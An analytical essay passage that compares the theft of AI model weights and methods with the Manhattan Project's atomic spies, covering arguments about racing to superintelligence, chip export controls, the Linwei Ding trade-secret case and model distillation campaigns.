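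This leaves an American project with a dilemma. Rivals can keep pace if their spying works, but if it fails, a rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent may attack the project's data centres and chip factories before the work is finished. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) adds that a project would be hard to hide, since a rival could monitor energy use and notice where leading researchers had gone.

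Both sides agree that spies are a serious threat and that a rival's superintelligence would be a disaster for the United States. Aschenbrenner also assumes that strict security can preserve a useful lead, while Katzke and Futerman assume that a rival would attack rather than accept defeat. If Katzke and Futerman are right, better security makes theft less likely but war more likely, and governments can avoid both only by agreeing not to build superintelligence.

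The atomic spies are evidence that a secret project can leak, but not that its rivals will keep pace, since the Soviet test came 49 months after the American one. They are not evidence of whether a rival without spies would attack, because the Soviet Union had spies at Los Alamos and, in 1945, had no missile that could have reached New Mexico. Katzke and Futerman support the risk of an attack with a war game about an AI race, in which the players who were behind regularly turned to military conflict. This is weak evidence, because players lose nothing real if a game ends in nuclear war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which cites their paper, describes a more specific danger, that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

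Imperfect security can still be useful, because a rival that learns a method a year late is worse off than one that learns it at once. Katzke and Futerman answer that a rival close enough to think it might win has less reason to attack, but then the leader has no time left for safety. A government therefore has to balance the danger of a close race against the danger of provoking an attack. This claim is more convincing than the simple dilemma, since security is a matter of degree.

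Their alternative depends on trust. They describe the choice between racing and holding back as a "trust dilemma", in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does, but would rather race than be the only one holding back. Their example uses payoffs of 10, 2, 1 and 0. To fit the description, a state must get 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if only its rival races. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better if

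10*p* > 1 + *p*

so *p* has to be more than one ninth, or about 11 per cent. This is why they think inspections need not be perfect.

The result depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If it were 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be more than 50 per cent sure of its rival. If it were more than 10, the state would race whatever it expected its rival to do. Aschenbrenner believes that an American victory would protect the free world and leave time to make AI safe, so he would presumably choose a high number. Katzke and Futerman choose a low one because they think the winner could lose control of its superintelligence, or the few people who controlled the superintelligence could end the winner's democracy. The history of the bomb can't settle this disagreement, because nobody could lose control of a bomb in the way a state might lose control of a superintelligence.

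Theft also makes their agreement harder to check. Katzke and Futerman rely on satellites and other intelligence methods to find the huge data centres that training a superintelligence would need. A government that stole the weights could skip the largest training run, which is the easiest part to detect.

Another critique, *Against Aschenbrenner*, argues that treating AI as a matter of national security helps create the dangerous rivalry Aschenbrenner says he is describing. The spy news of February 1946 gives this argument some support, since it made Americans less willing to share control of atomic energy. But the Soviets had already been spying for years, so the rivalry didn't depend on what Americans wrote about it.

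### A stolen model compared with a stolen design

Fuchs gave the Soviets instructions, but they still had to make plutonium and build the bomb. They tested it more than four years after he began to pass on the design. A thief who takes model weights already has the finished product. Aschenbrenner's comparison with duplicate bombs is therefore better than a comparison with blueprints, though it overstates what the thief gains in some ways and understates it in others.

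A duplicate bomb can explode only once, but a thief can copy weights with almost no effort and run as many copies as the available chips allow. The owner also keeps the original, so nothing goes missing to reveal the theft, whereas staff at Los Alamos would have noticed a stolen plutonium core. Fuchs also had to work inside the project and meet a courier, while a hacker in another country can steal weights without meeting an employee.

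A bomb needs only an aircraft to deliver it, while a large model needs many chips, a lot of electricity and people who can keep it running. A thief with few chips could use the model but could not serve millions of people or run thousands of automated researchers.

Stolen weights also lose value much faster than a stolen bomb design. The implosion design that Fuchs passed on in 1945 worked just as well in 1949. An AI model is soon out of date, because its owner and the thief both keep developing new ones. Suppose the thief's own models are six and a half months behind the leader's, and the thief has a stolen copy of the leader's model working four months after that model is completed. If both sides progress at the same speed, the thief will have an equally good model of its own only two and a half months later. A country with no serious AI industry would gain much more, since it might otherwise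 wait years for such a model.

This has two exceptions. A model that could help terrorists make a biological weapon would still be dangerous after a better model appeared. And a thief could use a model that does AI research to build its successor, which is why Aschenbrenner worries most about the theft of such a model. But he probably overstates the danger when he writes that any American lead would vanish. With the same model but much less compute than the United States, China could run fewer copies and would probably make slower progress.

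### Chips compared with uranium

The supply of chips limits what a thief can do with a stolen model, just as the supply of uranium limited what the Soviets could do with a stolen bomb design. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, and describes the Chinese industry as severely short of chips.

The supply of chips may be easier to control than uranium was. The Soviets eventually got round Groves's hold on uranium by finding their own ore, but advanced chips have to be manufactured. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) notes that companies make and package AI chips largely in Taiwan. A government that controls a few factories and their equipment could therefore hold back a rival for longer than Groves did. But the United States is also vulnerable because it depends on the same factories, and hidden flaws in imported components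 could let a rival spy on an American data centre without recruiting anyone.

Chips are harder to track than uranium, however. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues, who want governments to control computing hardware, see two limits to the comparison. Chips aren't radioactive, so they are harder to detect, and nothing in the nuclear case corresponds to the release of trained weights. A chip can also run one model after another for years, while a bomb uses up its uranium. A company might even rent chips abroad without importing any.

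Controls on chips and controls on information can reinforce each other, as GAA argued. Suppose a country's capability depends on its compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. If the leader has 16 times the compute and methods that are three times as efficient, its total advantage is 48-fold. If spies steal the methods, the advantage falls to 16-fold. If a rival can buy as many chips as it likes, the leader has only its threefold advantage in methods, and stealing the methods eliminates it.

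The case is even stronger for weights, because a thief who has them needs chips only to run the model, not to train it. A government that restricts chips but leaves weights unprotected protects only part of its lead. The resulting chip shortage also gives a rival more reason to steal and to develop more efficient methods. 80,000 Hours credits DeepSeek with getting much more out of fewer chips.

A rough calculation suggests that the chip shortage has set China back less than one might expect. Aschenbrenner thinks that more compute and better methods contribute about equally to progress, so their combined effect would grow about tenfold a year. At that rate, a 16-fold shortage of compute would put China about 14 months behind, but the measured gap is about six and a half months. The comparison is inexact because a country's total computing power is not the same as the amount one company uses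 for its best model. Still, Chinese companies have somehow made up for some of the shortage.

A rival can also use spies to obtain the hardware. According to a New York Times report cited by 80,000 Hours, American officials believe China recruited a woman close to the head of the chipmaker Nvidia to gather information and perhaps to encourage sales of the company's best chips.

### Staff who leave and companies that sell their models

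Unlike a Los Alamos physicist, who could not take a job in Moscow, an AI researcher can change employers and legally bring a great deal of experience. Aschenbrenner heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had emailed nearly everyone named on Google's Gemini paper to offer them senior positions. He also imagines a Chinese company offering $100 million to somebody who knows all of a laboratory's secrets. A government could restrict such moves, but fewer talented people might then join the laboratories.

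Private ownership gives companies a reason to neglect security. A company whose precautions slow its research by 10 per cent may fall behind a careless competitor, even though the country would benefit if every company took them. Aschenbrenner argues that the United States is better off making 90 per cent of its normal progress and keeping it as an advantage than progressing at full speed and keeping no advantage because everything leaks.

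Few leaks are that complete, so the comparison should allow for partial ones. Let *c* be the share of research speed that security costs, *f* the share of progress that leaks without it, and *g* the share that leaks with it. Security increases the progress that the leader keeps to itself if

(1 − *c*)(1 − *g*) > 1 − *f*

If security slows research by 10 per cent, reducing leaks from 50 to 40 per cent is just worthwhile, because the leader keeps 54 per cent instead of 50. Reducing them from 20 to 15 per cent leaves the leader worse off, with 76.5 per cent instead of 80. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* expects protection against the most capable states to slow research "a lot", including safety research. If it slowed research by 40 per cent, even perfect security would be worthwhile only if more than 40 per cent would otherwise leak. Precautions that slow research only a little are therefore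 easy to justify, but a new Los Alamos is much harder to justify unless leaks are very serious.

AI's civilian uses also make model weights harder to protect than plutonium. The army had no customers for its plutonium, so it could keep the material at a few guarded sites. AI companies sell access to their models, so they have to put the weights on the many machines that handle customers' requests. Aschenbrenner expects these machines to outnumber those used for training and thinks they need the same protection. A company could keep its most powerful model on isolated machines for its own use and sell access to a weaker one, but it would give up much of the income that pays for its research.

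### Klaus Fuchs and Linwei Ding

The AI theft with the fullest public record was committed by Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. This engineering detail was more like McNutt's plans of the Oak Ridge plant than the implosion design, and nobody accused Ding of stealing model weights.

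Ding copied text from Google's files into a notes application on his work laptop and turned the notes into PDF files, which helped him avoid immediate detection. While still at Google, he founded a company in China, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a company document saying "we just need to replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. Prosecutors said he had an intern swipe his badge at Google's offices while he was in China.

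| | Klaus Fuchs | Linwei Ding |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Worked on isotope separation and bomb theory, which few people knew together | Could open internal files, many of them available to over 160,000 people, according to his lawyers |
| Motive | Communism | Mainly profit, on the judge's reading of the evidence |
| Volume | A share of the roughly 10,000 pages that all the atomic spies passed | More than 2,000 pages |
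| Detection | Decrypted Soviet cables, seven or eight years after he began | A presentation to investors, about a year and a half after he began |
| Benefit to the receiver | Part of the one to two years that spies probably saved | None proved in court |
| Sentence | 14 years | One day less than a year |

The figure of 160,000 people comes from Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Ding's lawyers used it to argue that Google had not protected the files well enough for them to count as trade secrets. The jury disagreed, but the argument shows how private ownership changes the law, since Fuchs could not have defended himself by saying that Los Alamos was careless.

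In January 2026 the jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage verdicts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his finding that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Nothing at the trial indicated that Ding meant to give Chinese officials any secrets. The case therefore supports GAA's prediction that money would motivate AI spies more than it did atomic spies. It gives less support to the prediction about nationalism, although Ding wrote in an application for Chinese government funding that he wanted to help China match the world's best computing infrastructure.

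Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports that Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage verdicts, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* notes that Ding is appealing his conviction.

It is unclear whether anyone benefited from the theft, whereas in Fuchs's case historians can at least compare the Soviet bomb with the American one. Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. But Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that in October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other companies, saying that Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in the theft or benefited from it.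 China's commerce ministry replied that the country's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026) says that Zhisuan developed software to help train AI models, but not that it built anything comparable to Google's system.

Google caught Ding much sooner than the British caught Fuchs, but Ding attracted attention by promoting his company in public. A more careful thief might have gone unnoticed for longer. Aschenbrenner called the case "probably just the tip of the iceberg", and he may be right, but we can't estimate the number of undetected thieves from a single case.

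### Copying a model through its answers

In 2026 American officials and companies complained more about distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. The developer needs only access to a model sold to the public, so it can do this without a spy and without seeing the weights. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), three American agencies said in September that six Chinese companies had used this method on a large scale to copy abilities from leading American models.

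According to International Business Times' *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in February more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts, which it attributed to three Chinese laboratories. In September OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users and linked its core to people connected with Moonshot AI. Moonshot, a Chinese company, has denied building its models this way. A later claim that Moonshot and DeepSeek copied OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, rests largely on anonymous sources, and nobody has published the records that would confirm it.

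The Soviets had no equivalent of distillation, since they could not pay to use American bombs and learn from the results how to build their own. Distillation is possible only because AI is a commercial product. Even a perfectly secure laboratory could not prevent it while selling its best model to the public, but a company can make it harder. Anthropic said early evidence suggested that its new safeguards had cut the data collected for distillation by 90 to 99 per cent.

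Ordinary office software is another weak point. In October 2026, the blogger thezvi reported in *AI #192* that security testers had got into Anthropic's internal messaging system through flaws in other companies' products. Such messages would be more likely to reveal methods and plans than to contain weights. A foreign intelligence service might have found the same flaws and would have kept its access secret.

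### Hatz's defence of comparing different technologies

Model weights differ from bomb designs in many ways. In her review of 43 works, Hatz argues that critics who reject comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons over such differences misunderstand what the comparisons are for. They usually point out that AI is software with many civilian uses, that private companies develop it and that governments disagree about its dangers. Hatz accepts these differences but finds that most authors are not trying to copy nuclear policy directly.

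She identifies three other uses. The nuclear case supplies concepts, such as deterrence, that help people describe a rivalry and say exactly how AI differs. It shows what may fail, and one of her examples is Ord's argument about leaks. It also makes radical proposals easier to discuss, because governments once seriously considered placing atomic energy under international control. Differences between the nuclear case and AI can also be informative. For example, if inspectors could find a uranium plant but not a copied file, that is a reason to inspect data centres.

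Her defence is convincing for concepts and for widening the range of proposals, but less so for warnings. Ord's warning that secrets leak applies to AI only if AI laboratories resemble Los Alamos in relevant ways, such as having staff whom a rival can recruit. Hatz also selected works that drew on the nuclear case and made recommendations for AI, and left out those that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory. Her sample therefore consists mostly of works by people who already found the comparison useful, and it shows how they used it but not whether their conclusions were right.

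Her defence also doesn't cover numerical predictions. Somebody can learn from the atomic spies that a rival needs materials as well as designs without assuming that AI resembles a bomb. But predicting how long an AI lead will last from the 49-month Soviet lag requires assuming that a rival's remaining work after a theft would take about as long as mining uranium and making plutonium did.
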